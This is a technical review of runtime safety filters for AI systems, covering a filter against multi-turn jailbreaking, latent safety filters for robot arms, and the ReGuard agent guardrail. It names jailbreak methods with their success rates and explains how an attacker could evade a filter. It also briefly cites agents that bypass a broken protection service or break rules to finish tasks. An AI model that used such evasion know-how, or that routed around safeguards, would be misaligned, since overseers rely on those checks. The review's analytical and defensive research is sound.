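Theorem 1 of the paper applies to any filter with a fallback policy, a monitor and a switching rule. According to the theorem, if the monitor rates the starting state as safe under the fallback, the AI never enters its inferred failure set, whatever its ordinary policy proposes and whatever the person does within the bound.

The paper gives no proof, but the usual argument for safety filters applies, because each allowed action leaves the fallback available for the next step. This argument requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. Bajcsy and Fisac state this condition only in the text after the theorem. The theorem is false without it, because a monitor that approves everything also approves the starting state. Adding the condition makes the theorem correct, but the theorem doesn't show how to build such a monitor, which is the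 hard part.

The conclusion also covers only failures that the AI infers. A chatbot that never classifies anything as dangerous has an empty inferred failure set, so it satisfies the theorem whatever happens to the child. To protect the child, the inferred set must include the AI's internal state whenever a real failure occurs. For this reason, the definition includes every state in which a failure may have occurred, but that doesn't help if the AI wrongly represents the bowl as certainly ceramic.

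Bajcsy and Fisac expect the assurances to grow stronger as models become more capable. Better models should recognise more hazards and predict people more accurately. But the description of the situation, the failure judgement and the bound on human behaviour all come from the internal state, so one error there can corrupt all three. If the internal state represents the child as an adult who knows about metal and microwaves, the bound may exclude the metal bowl, making V positive.

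### An average where the worst case belongs

The paper's recursive equation for V contains a further problem. In the notation used here, it reads

V(z) = max over AI actions of min over human actions of min{ margin(z), E[V(next z)] },

where E is the average over the observations the AI may receive. The safe set, by contrast, demands that the AI avoid failure at every future time.

Suppose the kitchen has only one bowl, and the chatbot hasn't been told whether it is ceramic or metal. The present margin is +1. The chatbot tells the child to start the microwave and then receives a photo. There is a 90% chance that the photo shows a ceramic bowl, in which case the value from then on is +2, and a 10% chance that it shows a metal bowl on fire, in which case the value is −10. The average is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = +0.8, so the equation gives V = +0.8 for this message. A filter would let the message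 pass, even though it leads to a fire one time in ten.

The result is also higher than the average smallest margin. The smallest margin is +1 with the ceramic bowl and −10 with the metal one, which averages −0.1. The equation gives a higher number because it averages over the possible futures before comparing that average with the present.

A positive V from this equation therefore guarantees safety for all future time only if the observations are predictable. This also affects the theorem, because the paper uses the equation to define its "perfect filter". That filter's monitor can approve a message after which the fallback sometimes fails.

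Replacing the average with the minimum over all possible observations would fix the equation. The chatbot would then have to ask about the bowl before suggesting the microwave. The alternative is to keep the probabilities and promise only that failures are rare. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only such statistical assurances to be possible in the foreseeable future, and warn that very unlikely disasters could still happen.

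### A learned barrier for dialogue

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built and tested a filter for a narrower problem, multi-turn jailbreaking. Jailbreaking is trying to talk a model into answers it should refuse. In the multi-turn version, a user spreads the attempt over several messages that each look harmless. Failure means that the model produces harmful text, and the filter tries to prevent this by blocking a user's message before it reaches the model.

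Hu and colleagues first turn each message into a vector of 768 numbers with an existing embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They argue that the latest vectors are not a complete state, because the model's reply also depends on earlier turns. A small neural network therefore learns a state x that carries information forward:

x after this turn = f(x before this turn, user's message).

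A second network uses the new state and the message to predict the embedding of the model's reply. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions.

The state does not include the model's actual reply, so two conversations with the same user messages have the same state, even if the model refused in one and complied in the other. Hu and colleagues assume that replies to the same messages have consistent embeddings. This lets them train on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo alone and use the filter with other models, but models differ in how often they comply.

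A third network predicts how harmful the reply to a message will be. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, supplies the training labels, on a scale from 1 to 5 where only 5 counts as unsafe. With the signs reversed to match the convention used here, the filter computes

gap(x, message) = highest probability of any safe score − probability of score 5

and blocks the message if the gap is at or below a threshold η.

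The barrier function of a state is the smallest gap over all messages that a user might reasonably send next, minus η. If it is positive, none of these messages should draw a harmful reply. By the paper's theorem, the model stays safe if the barrier is positive at every turn and remains positive after every reasonable message. But the proof assumes that the predicted score equals the actual one, much as Theorem 1 of Bajcsy and Fisac assumes a correct monitor.

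Nobody can list all reasonable messages, so training uses recorded attacks and assumes that each message in them is the worst possible. The training objective has four terms. Two measure the errors in predicting replies and scores. A third, as printed, makes the predictor more confident about messages it already rates as unsafe. The fourth is meant to produce forward invariance by penalising the predictor, on every turn except the last three, for rating the next recorded message as unsafe. This penalty covers only the recorded message, although the theorem requires the same condition to hold for all reasonable messages.

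The fourth term still helps in practice. Without it, an attack called ActorAttack succeeded against the filtered GPT-3.5-turbo in 38.5% of cases, compared with 13.5% with it.

In operation, the filter checks only the message the user has sent and doesn't search for worst-case messages. Predicting one step ahead is enough to prevent harmful text if the prediction is correct, because the filter can block any message, so no conversation reaches a point where harmful text is unavoidable. One step may not be enough in the kitchen example, because blocking a message doesn't remove the bowl from the microwave.

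### How well the barrier works

Hu and colleagues tested the filter with 200 harmful requests and three attack methods. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which an attack obtained a harmful answer. The results for GPT-4o show how much depends on the threshold:

| | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.0001 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 60.0% | 21.0% | 19.0% | 3.5% |
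| Crescendo success | 56.5% | 48.5% | 48.0% | 26.0% |
| Opposite-day success | 72.5% | 64.5% | 68.0% | 32.5% |
| Correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 87.0% | 85.1% | 84.1% | 62.7% |

At a threshold of zero, almost half of the Crescendo attacks and most of the Opposite-day attacks still succeed. The strictest setting stops many more, but it also blocks 28% of the exam questions that GPT-4o would otherwise have answered correctly. Hu and colleagues attribute this to questions on unfamiliar topics being asked without context. The filter does much less damage in ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn helpfulness from 1 to 10, GPT-4o falls from 9.35 to 8.77. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can look dangerous, its refusal rate rises from 0.4% to 2.6%.

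A change of 0.001 can matter this much because some ratings lie close to zero. In one conversation about heist films, the gap was 0.56 for the first message and 0.001 for the third. The sixth had a gap of −0.0002, so the filter blocked it. A replacement with a gap of 0.0009 passed and drew a harmless reply, but the strictest setting would have blocked that message too.

The filter worked on some attacks it had not seen in training. When Hu and colleagues left ActorAttack and Opposite-day out of the training data, the filter still reduced ActorAttack's success rate against Llama-3-8B, a small open model, from 42.5% to 17.5%, and Opposite-day's from 40.5% to 15%. They also tested an attacker who could see the filter's ratings and each time sent whichever of three candidate messages the filter rated most unsafe. Success against the filtered GPT-3.5-turbo rose only from 43% to 43.5%. This is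 weak evidence that the filter resists evasion, because the filter is most likely to block the message it rates most unsafe, and someone trying to get past it would send the one rated safest.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results for the barrier. It tested the barrier and a competing defence of its own on Llama-3.1-8B, using 120 harmful requests and seven attack methods. The barrier lowered the average attack success rate from 74.9% to 50.6%. The reduction was large for ActorAttack (45% to 7.5%) and ICON (86.7% to 7.5%), but small for X-Teaming (90.8% to 85.8%) and Chain-of-Attacks (98.3% to 87.4%). The choice of attacks in Hu and colleagues' training data does not fully explain these differences, because the barrier worked well against ICON, which was not included, while Crescendo, which was, still succeeded 60% of the time.

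The defence by Miah and colleagues reached an average of 14.5%. Before each reply, it trains the model to write out signs of manipulation and both an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation. Unlike the barrier's state, its input includes the model's earlier replies. The 2026 paper *One Turn Too Late* also takes the model's reply into account before it is sent. It looks for the earliest turn at which the planned reply, combined with the earlier conversation, would give the user enough information to cause harm.

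## What happens when the safe set is computed inside a generative world model?

Hu and colleagues' dialogue filter predicts one reply ahead. For robots, Nakamura and colleagues computed a full safety value function on learned states, which can show many steps in advance that a failure has become unavoidable. Their main example is a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Anyone can recognise a spill in a camera image, but nobody can write a usable formula for how a soft bag and its contents move. The filter also has to act before a spill is visible, because once the arm has yanked up the closed end of the bag, the Skittles will fall out whatever the arm does next.

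### Learning to foresee a spill

The method starts with a world model, a generative model that predicts what a robot will observe after an action. An encoder turns the camera images and the arm's position readings into a latent state z, a list of numbers that stands in for the true state of the world. A transition model predicts the next z from the current z and an action. For the Skittles task, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recorded runs. The arm moved at random in 1,000 runs, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150.

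They then hand-labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a small network to give a positive number to safe latent states and a negative number to failures. This classifier replaces the margin function, but unlike the distance to a wall, its output is reliable only in its sign.

Finally, reinforcement learning approximates the safety value function V, using the discounted safety Bellman equation with latent states in place of true ones. Computing V on a grid would be impractical, since the latent state z had 544 dimensions even in a simple car experiment. The trial runs are simulated inside the world model. A program encodes a recorded image, chooses actions and uses the transition model to predict the results, so learning V requires no further spills. In the car experiment, the simulated runs lasted at most 25 steps, to keep them from drifting too far from the training data. The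 same training also produces the fallback policy.

On the real arm, the filter runs 15 times per second. It predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to and switches to the fallback if V at that state is 0.3 or less. This threshold leaves some room for errors and delays.

### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

The car experiment has a known correct answer because it can be solved on a grid. A simulated car drives at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. The latent filter, which received only images and the car's heading, wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Nakamura and colleagues also started the car in 250 states from which a perfect controller avoids the obstacle. The fallback policy avoided it from 240 of them, and a policy trained on the true state did so from 246.

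In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one unsafe run, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen. The comparison below covers 50 runs per method. The other filter estimates the risk of a future failure and intervenes when that risk exceeds a chosen level.

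| | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, level 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, level 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced the number of runs with a toppled block from 18 to 10. This is encouraging, but with so few runs, chance could account for part of the reduction.

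For the hardware test, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad controller to imitate a person lifting the bag by its closed end. This worked in the demonstrations because the bag was sealed inside. With an open bag, the controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4 runs, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. A well-trained controller lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

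The filter also prevented spills when the Skittles bag was a different colour or the tablecloth was black. It failed with the stiffer bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's. With the Classic bag, it began to override the arm before the spill but couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represents the new bags much like the old ones, but the transition model mispredicts how the new bags move.

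Switching abruptly to the fallback can also spoil the robot's task. Control barrier functions intervene more smoothly, but Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that these value functions are unsuitable for that purpose. One reason is that the margin means little beyond its sign. Another is that V is trained only on the fallback's actions, so it is inaccurate for the actions other controllers propose.

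### Imagined escapes

A world model can predict a safe outcome for an action that ends in a crash. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, demonstrate this with a simulated car whose training data contain no examples of it entering a forbidden area. When the world model predicts what happens as the car drives into that area, the car suddenly jumps to a safe place. V is learned from these predictions, so it is too high where the car is in danger. Checking whether the predicted state looks unusual doesn't help much, because a car in a safe place looks normal.

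Seo and colleagues therefore check the prediction step itself. They train five or ten small networks, depending on the task, to predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution. The uncertainty u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all networks predict the same wide spread, because a falling block really could land anywhere, u is zero. If each confidently predicts a different landing place, u is large. The new margin function treats high uncertainty as a failure:

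new margin = min{ margin(z), κ · (ε − u) },

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ a positive scale factor. Because V is computed from this margin, the filter also avoids states from which the robot can no longer escape unfamiliar territory.

Seo and colleagues set ε using conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives thresholds from held-out data. In one task, they had 100 held-out runs. For each run, they found the uncertainty level that 95% of its steps stayed below, then set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 levels. For a new run of the same kind, there is at least a 95% chance that 95% or more of its steps will stay below ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but not the number of unfamiliar dangers the filter misses, which matters most for safety.

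In practice, the gains were often large:

- For a car trained on 1,000 cautious runs and 50 random ones, the share of unsafe states rated as safe fell from 30% to 5%. In 181 difficult starts, the car stayed safe 82% of the time instead of 63%.
- When a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, it failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with the new one. The share of unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%.
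- On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences that had brought down the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the original filter and 8% with the new one.

However, both filters kept the car safe about equally often from all safe starting states (98% with the original and 97% with the new one). With 500 random runs in the training data instead of 50, they also classified states equally well. For the car at least, the uncertainty check mainly makes up for missing data.

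### When all the networks agree on a wrong prediction

The networks learn from the same data, so they may agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch where a simulated car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. Seo and colleagues' uncertainty measure stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next camera image. The filter draws a ball around its next prediction and uses the lowest V inside it. The ball grows, up to a fixed maximum, when recent errors exceed its radius too often, and shrinks otherwise. On the slippery patch, the prediction error jumped, the lowest V dropped, and the filter steered the car away in time.

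Cao and Bansal then tested the method on a real arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received images ten steps late, the best competing filter rescued only half as many failing runs as theirs did. The method's theorem covers prediction errors rather than failures. With the settings from their simulated arm experiment and a run of 100 steps, the error may exceed the radius in up to 47% of steps. The method can also react to an error only after observing it, and they acknowledge that it offers no formal safety guarantee.

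### Averages and shared representations

Even a well-trained world model can lead to errors in the safety filter if outcomes are uncertain. The latent Bellman equation averages V over the predicted next states, and the average can hide a bad outcome. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, describe an arm that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg or flip it over, depending on how oily the spatula is.

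Seo and Bajcsy replace the average outcome with the worst plausible one, chosen by an imagined opponent. An engineer can bound wind in metres per second, but a latent state has no physical units, so they require the opponent's predictions to stay close to the world model's own and to lead to states resembling the training data. They use conformal prediction to set both limits.

In a simulation where an arm slides one block onto another, failures fell from 54% to 19% and successes rose from 44% to 73%. With the averaging filter, failures stayed at 54%. Without the second limit, the opponent produced physically impossible falls and the arm never completed the task. With the real egg, failures fell from 44% to 13%.

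Other errors come from the encoder. If it discards an obstacle's position, for example, safe and dangerous scenes look the same to the filter, like the two mushroom lists in the earlier example. The filter then has to block safe actions along with dangerous ones.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups recorded pairs of latent states and actions into cells of similar cases, and defines the overlap as the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded dangerous case must also block at least this share of the safe cases. In a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had a lower overlap than the world model's encoder, whether or not the world model had also been trained on those labels. The filter using the separate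 encoder also blocked the fewest safe actions.

Mootz and colleagues calibrate the filter on held-out dangerous actions. This still caps the probability of accepting a dangerous action, whatever the quality of the encoder, though a poor encoder typically causes more refusals. The cap depends on new dangers resembling those in the calibration data, and it applies to each dangerous proposal separately, so the risk can add up over a long run.

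### Constraints in words and new robot bodies

Each of these filters has a fixed failure set, so a new constraint normally requires learning V again. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) made V depend on an image of the situation to avoid, which a user can supply at run time. Tabbara and colleagues replaced the image with a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". A pretrained robot model combines the camera images, the sentence and the arm's position into one vector, and V is a function of this vector and the proposed action.

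Their filter learns from runs in a simulator rather than in a world model's imagination, and the simulator's exact distances define failure. The sentence thus selects a constraint whose formula a programmer has already written. In 50 test scenes per task, the filter made the robot safer but often kept it from doing its job:

| | No filter | Filter using images and words |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a block: runs with a collision | 76% | 46% |
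| Placing a block: completed runs | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: runs with a collision | 84% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: correct order | 0% | 80% |

In the block-placing task, Tabbara and colleagues also steered the arm at one of two objects to test whether the constraint's wording mattered. The arm touched the object named in the constraint in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%. With objects that had not appeared in the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the wording made little difference. New block colours caused fewer problems, and with three blocks the order was correct in 82% of runs.

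A model that understands images and text could in principle judge failures directly from the sentence, without a formula. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy of the eleven such models that Tabbara and colleagues tested. It recognised 95% of harmless scenes but only 56% of failures, so a filter that took its failure set from this model would miss almost half of the violations.

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter for several robot bodies. The same hand movement can swing a long arm into an obstacle that a short arm clears, so the latent state includes the position and speed of every link of the arm. After training on four simulated two-armed robots, the filter reduced collisions on a fifth robot, and training on more bodies improved the results.

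### Why text is harder

People who look at a photo of the table will agree on whether sweets have spilled, but they may disagree on whether a paragraph is harmful, and the harm may depend on what a reader later does with it. A robot also gets a new camera image within a fraction of a second, which shows whether its last prediction was right. Cao and Bansal's correction depends on this feedback, but a chatbot that has told a child to use the microwave usually can't see what happens next.

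The form of the actions also helps. A typical command to the arm has seven numbers, six for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper. Small changes to these numbers usually have small effects, so a learning program can improve an action step by step. A language model instead chooses among tens of thousands of separate tokens, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction. ReGuard is the counterpart of these filters for text-based agents, which are an intermediate case because a program can check, for example, whether a file has been deleted.

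For text, a filter can generate real continuations by running the language model itself, rather than using a second model to predict them. It needs a learned world model only to predict things outside the language model, such as the user's next message or the result of a tool call.

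## Can a guardrail learn which situations an AI agent can still recover from?

An AI agent can cause harm by refusing to act. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle and a safety program blocks its next command, the car keeps moving and hits the obstacle. Pandya and colleagues made this argument in October 2025 and built a guardrail based on it, called ReGuard (Recovery Guardrail). A guardrail is a program that checks what a model receives or produces while people use it. Most guardrails block requests or answers they classify as harmful. In control terms, they have a monitor, but their only fallback policy is to stop. ReGuard learns a monitor and a fallback policy together.

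### Failure in the world rather than in the text

The paper models the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions without seeing the full state. The world has a true state s, but the agent receives only a text observation of it, such as the content of a web page. The agent then writes an action a, a sequence of tokens. A program turns this text into a physical action, such as turning the wheel, or a person acts on it as advice. The world then moves to a new state s′.

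The margin function depends on the state s, not on the wording of the action. For a shopping assistant with a budget of $50, the margin is $50 minus the cart's total. A command to remove an item from the cart contains nothing for a text classifier to flag. But if the agent can make only a few more changes, removing the wrong item can leave it unable to bring the total within budget.

The guardrail has to work from a latent state z, which encodes the recent observations and actions. The latent safe set contains every z from which some policy keeps the world out of the failure set for all future time. Pandya and colleagues assume a decoder that maps each z to a single world state. But several world states may fit the same text, for example if the page doesn't show whether the last click went through. They note that all of these states would then have to lie outside the failure set, but they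 leave this case to the existing worst-case theory, so their analysis doesn't cover uncertainty about the current state.

### One function as monitor and fallback

ReGuard learns a function Q(z, a), which gives the safety value that remains if the agent takes action a now and then acts as safely as possible. The monitor allows a proposed action if its Q value is positive. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes the action with the highest Q value.

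In one of the paper's test runs, a cart contains seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. The agent may remove five before checkout, so two will remain. The cheapest pair costs $31.46, which is $18.54 under the budget, so the value at the start is +18.54.

Llama-3.1-8B first removed the $68.50 item and the $23.95 item. Neither removal did harm, because the cheapest pair was still in the cart and the three removals left were enough to remove the rest. Then it removed the $14.47 item. The cheapest remaining pair cost $50.99, so Q for that click was −0.99, and the agent could no longer recover, even with two removals left. It checked out at $118.98. A filter with the exact Q would have blocked the third click and removed a more expensive item instead.

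These values count the margin only at checkout. The paper's printed definition doesn't match the shopping task, because it takes the smallest margin at any time. The full cart costs $469.89, so every policy fails immediately under that definition.

### Training a language model to produce safety values

Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, so that the scores from which it computes its token probabilities become Q-values. The training follows a discounted safety equation:

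Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · margin(s′) + γ · min{ margin(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here z′ is the next latent state, a′ is the next action, and γ is 0.99. During training, a simulator carries out each action and returns the true margin, so ReGuard doesn't need the imagined outcomes or the trained failure classifier that the robot filters in the previous section learned from. After training, ReGuard takes only text as input.

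This is the older form of discounting. El-Hajj and colleagues criticise it for changing what the value means, but the change should be small here because γ is 0.99 and the tasks are short.

An action can consist of many tokens, but the world doesn't change until the model has finished writing, so only the token that ends the text counts as a time step. For earlier tokens, training uses the present margin and sets γ to 1, so a long sentence isn't discounted more than a short one.

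Models trained purely for a goal other than good language tend to drift into gibberish. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. Such a penalty would shift the Q-values, so their sign would no longer separate safe from unsafe. Pandya and colleagues instead restrict ReGuard to the original model's most likely tokens, taking just enough of them to cover 90% of the probability. The fallback therefore can't select a safe action that the original model would hardly ever write.

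For whole sentences, this restriction wasn't enough to keep the text coherent. When ReGuard gives advice, it therefore blends the two sets of scores:

probability of a token ∝ exp( (original score + β · Q) / T )

The temperature T is 1 and β is 38. β is large because the Q-values are mostly around 0.5 to 1, while the original scores average 20 to 30.

Suppose the original model scores two tokens at 25 and 23, and their Q-values are −0.02 and +0.02. The original model alone would choose the first token with 88% probability. After blending, the scores are 24.24 and 23.76, and the first token still has a 62% probability, although its Q-value is negative. Blending makes safer wording more likely but doesn't rule out unsafe wording. The fallback in use can therefore be worse than the one Q describes, which always picks the token with the highest Q-value.

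### Steering a car from a text description

In the first environment, a simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s and has to pass two round obstacles without leaving the road. Every half second, the guardrail receives the distances and angles to the obstacles, the goal and the edges of the road, then chooses left, straight or right. The car can't brake, and its turning radius is 12 m. If it is heading straight for the edge of the road, it needs 12 m to turn away, so from 11 m it will leave the road whatever the guardrail chooses.

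Pandya and colleagues call this a standard toy problem and stress that they don't recommend language models for driving cars. They chose it because they could also train a filter that sees the car's true position and heading, which serves as an approximate upper limit. In the following comparison, each guardrail steered the whole way instead of correcting another driver:

| | Reached the goal safely | Hit an obstacle or left the road |
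|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard's failure rate was about 6 percentage points higher than that of the filter given the true state. That filter's failures probably include runs in which the car could not have been saved from its starting position. The last five rows show results for general-purpose models from 2025 that were not trained for the task, and GPT-5 ran on its lowest thinking setting, so these results don't indicate how well current models would do.

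ReGuard's success rate is also partly due to how the task was set up. For driving, the training equation has an extra term for the goal, so Q is positive only if the car can reach the goal without failing on the way. The fallback therefore finishes the drive as well as avoiding the obstacles, whereas an ordinary safety filter would only avoid them. The two obstacles are also in the same places throughout, so we can't tell from the results how ReGuard would do on a new course.

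ReGuard was very good at recognising which states a capable driver could still recover from. Its F1 score was 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true-state filter. It was much worse at judging whether its own fallback would succeed after a particular action. It approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback would succeed, but also 44% of those after which the fallback would fail.

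Pandya and colleagues conclude that the learned function overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. This is a serious weakness, because a safety filter works only if every approved action leaves the fallback able to recover. Discounting is unlikely to be the cause, because in tasks with a goal the exact discounted solution errs on the side of caution. The overestimate probably comes from imperfect training. A threshold somewhat above zero might catch more of the bad actions, but the filter would also intervene more often.

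GPT-5 made the opposite mistake. It rejected 98% of the actions after which its own steering would have kept the car safe, so as a filter it would override almost every action.

ReGuard also works as a filter for other models without needing their weights. The same trained guardrail supervised three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and raised the success rate of each. A competing monitor that could only stop the car had fewer failures, but only because each stop ended the simulation.

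### Full carts and a stubborn driver

The shopping experiment used only eight starting carts. ReGuard got seven of them under budget (87.5%), as did GPT-4o without any special training. Llama-3.1-8B and the original Llama-3.2-1B each got five, and Llama-3.2-3B got four. ReGuard's training therefore improved its result by two carts, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Pandya and colleagues suggest that large models may already have good recovery policies for tasks that are common on the web.

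ReGuard's solution for the cart in the earlier example was adequate but not the best. It removed the $14.47 item first, which reduced the achievable margin from $18.54 to $9.06, and then made no further mistakes. The task also excludes the simplest safe action, leaving the shop without paying, which would keep the budget safe in all eight cases. Instead, checkout follows once the agent has used up its removals.

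In the third environment, ReGuard can't touch the steering wheel and gives spoken-style advice to a driver, played by Llama-3.1-8B. One version of the driver has no special personality. The other follows advice only if it sounds particularly urgent, and otherwise does something different from what ReGuard recommends. Each cell gives the share of runs that reached the goal, followed by the share that failed:

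| | Ordinary driver | Driver who wants urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.2-1B advises at every step | 82.4% / 16.6% | 42.9% / 56.7% |
| ReGuard advises at every step | 84.9% / 15.1% | 53.3% / 46.5% |
| Driver alone | 44.9% / 54.7% | 26.4% / 67.8% |
| ReGuard advises when it sees danger | 64.2% / 25.4% | 41.6% / 57.1% |

When ReGuard spoke up only in danger, it did so at 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the other.

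The experiment tests ReGuard's persuasion more than its judgement, because the prompt already contained the correct manoeuvre, which the true-state filter had worked out. For the second driver, the prompt also explained that only urgent advice would be followed. In one run, ReGuard warned this driver of the danger ahead and wrote "RIGHT" in capitals, while it told the ordinary driver that a left turn would bring the goal closer. The second driver still failed in almost half of the runs, even with advice at every step.

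### From the worst case to the average

Two of ReGuard's authors, Bajcsy and Fisac, had proposed the 2024 game between an AI and a virtual adversary. Its equation took a minimum over the person's actions and an average over the AI's observations. ReGuard's version drops the minimum:

V(z) = max over AI actions of min{ margin(s′), E[V(next z)] },

where the average E now covers the next state of the world as well as the next observation.

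One improvement is that the margin now measures what happened in the simulator rather than the AI's estimate of it, so an AI can no longer count as safe just by failing to detect danger.

The other change makes the person part of the dynamics, so ReGuard's values apply at best to people who react like the simulated driver. It also removes the hoped-for protection against manipulation, because training an adviser against one particular driver rewards whatever wording influences that driver.

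Even without a person involved, the average can hide a failure, as it did with the metal bowl. It also mixes how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. Suppose three items remain in the cart, at $14.47, $16.99 and $68.50, and the agent has one removal left. The shop's website ignores one click in ten. If the removal works, the margin is +18.54, and if it doesn't, the margin is −49.96. The average is +11.69, so the state counts as safe. If the third item cost $300 instead, the average would be about −11.5, and the state would count as unsafe. In both cases the agent breaks the budget one time in ten. (The printed equation has a further flaw, because margin(s′) stands outside the average even though s′ is not yet known when the agent chooses. Training gets around this by averaging over outcomes from the simulator.)

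The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rejects expected values of this kind for constraints that must always hold. It describes an alternative that replaces the margin with 1 for failure and 0 for everything else, so that the average over possible runs is the probability of ever failing. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how to learn this probability step by step. In the shopping example, the probability for this cart would be 10%, which is too high for a designer who accepts at most 1%. Unlike the margin, however, the probability doesn't indicate how narrowly a safe run avoided failure.

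Pandya and colleagues say that ReGuard has no formal guarantee. They suggest that conformal prediction could provide a statistical guarantee after training, but they don't carry this out. Their driving test also couldn't show the drawbacks of averaging, because the car's motion isn't random and the obstacles don't move.

### When stopping is the safe action

An agent needs a recovery policy only where stopping does harm. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) assumes that the agent can always stop safely by taking an action called HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the episode. Every state outside the failure set therefore belongs to the safe set. The filter only has to make sure that the next action doesn't itself cause a failure, so nobody has to find out which situations allow a recovery.

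Stopping is plausibly safe for an agent doing much office work. For example, an agent that stops before sending an email usually harms nobody. Stopping is less likely to be safe when the agent has deleted the old copy of a file but has not yet written the new one.

Other researchers recommend that agents generally stop when in doubt. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that agents become safer if they may quit selectively. In its strictest version, the agent must quit if it can't rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions. In the benchmark *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent should likewise halt at once when it discovers mid-task that continuing would cause unforeseen harm. But the benchmark doesn't reward giving up too early. For example, if one email tool breaks and another can do the same job, the agent should use the other.

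Recovery can also create new dangers. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines agents that run into a temporary failure of a protection service, with no attacker involved. An agent looking for another way to finish its task may choose a route without the protection. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) describes agents that complete their tasks only by taking shortcuts that break the rules. In both cases the agent is trying to finish its task, whereas ReGuard's fallback is designed to restore safety. Still, ReGuard protects only what its margin function measures, so a recovery that brings the cart under $50 may remove the one item the user wanted.

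### Training without a reliable simulator

Pandya and colleagues name two main limits. The guardrail applies to one fixed safety rule, so a new kind of constraint requires new training. The robot filters that accept a constraint as an image or a sentence don't have this limit. Training took 66 hours on one graphics processor for driving and 150 hours for shopping. It also requires a simulator that reliably reports whether an action led to harm. Such a simulator is easy to build for a car moving on a flat surface or a shopping cart with prices. An agent that handles email, code and payments can cause harm in far more ways, and no simulator reproduces many of its tasks.

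One alternative is to have a language model predict the consequences of each action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this with four recent models as agents. In the strictest setting, a guardrail checked each proposed action and sent it back for revision if the predicted outcome looked dangerous. In digital workflows, this raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but it used about six times as many tokens and lowered task completion by up to 8 points. In simulated household tasks, the share of tasks confirmed as completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

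The predictions were often unreliable several steps ahead, where recovery depends on them. Several models that recognised immediate risks missed many more of the later ones. *DreamGuard* (2026) reports better results with a learned model of risk, which intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. That figure measures how early the guardrail intervenes, not whether the agent can still recover.

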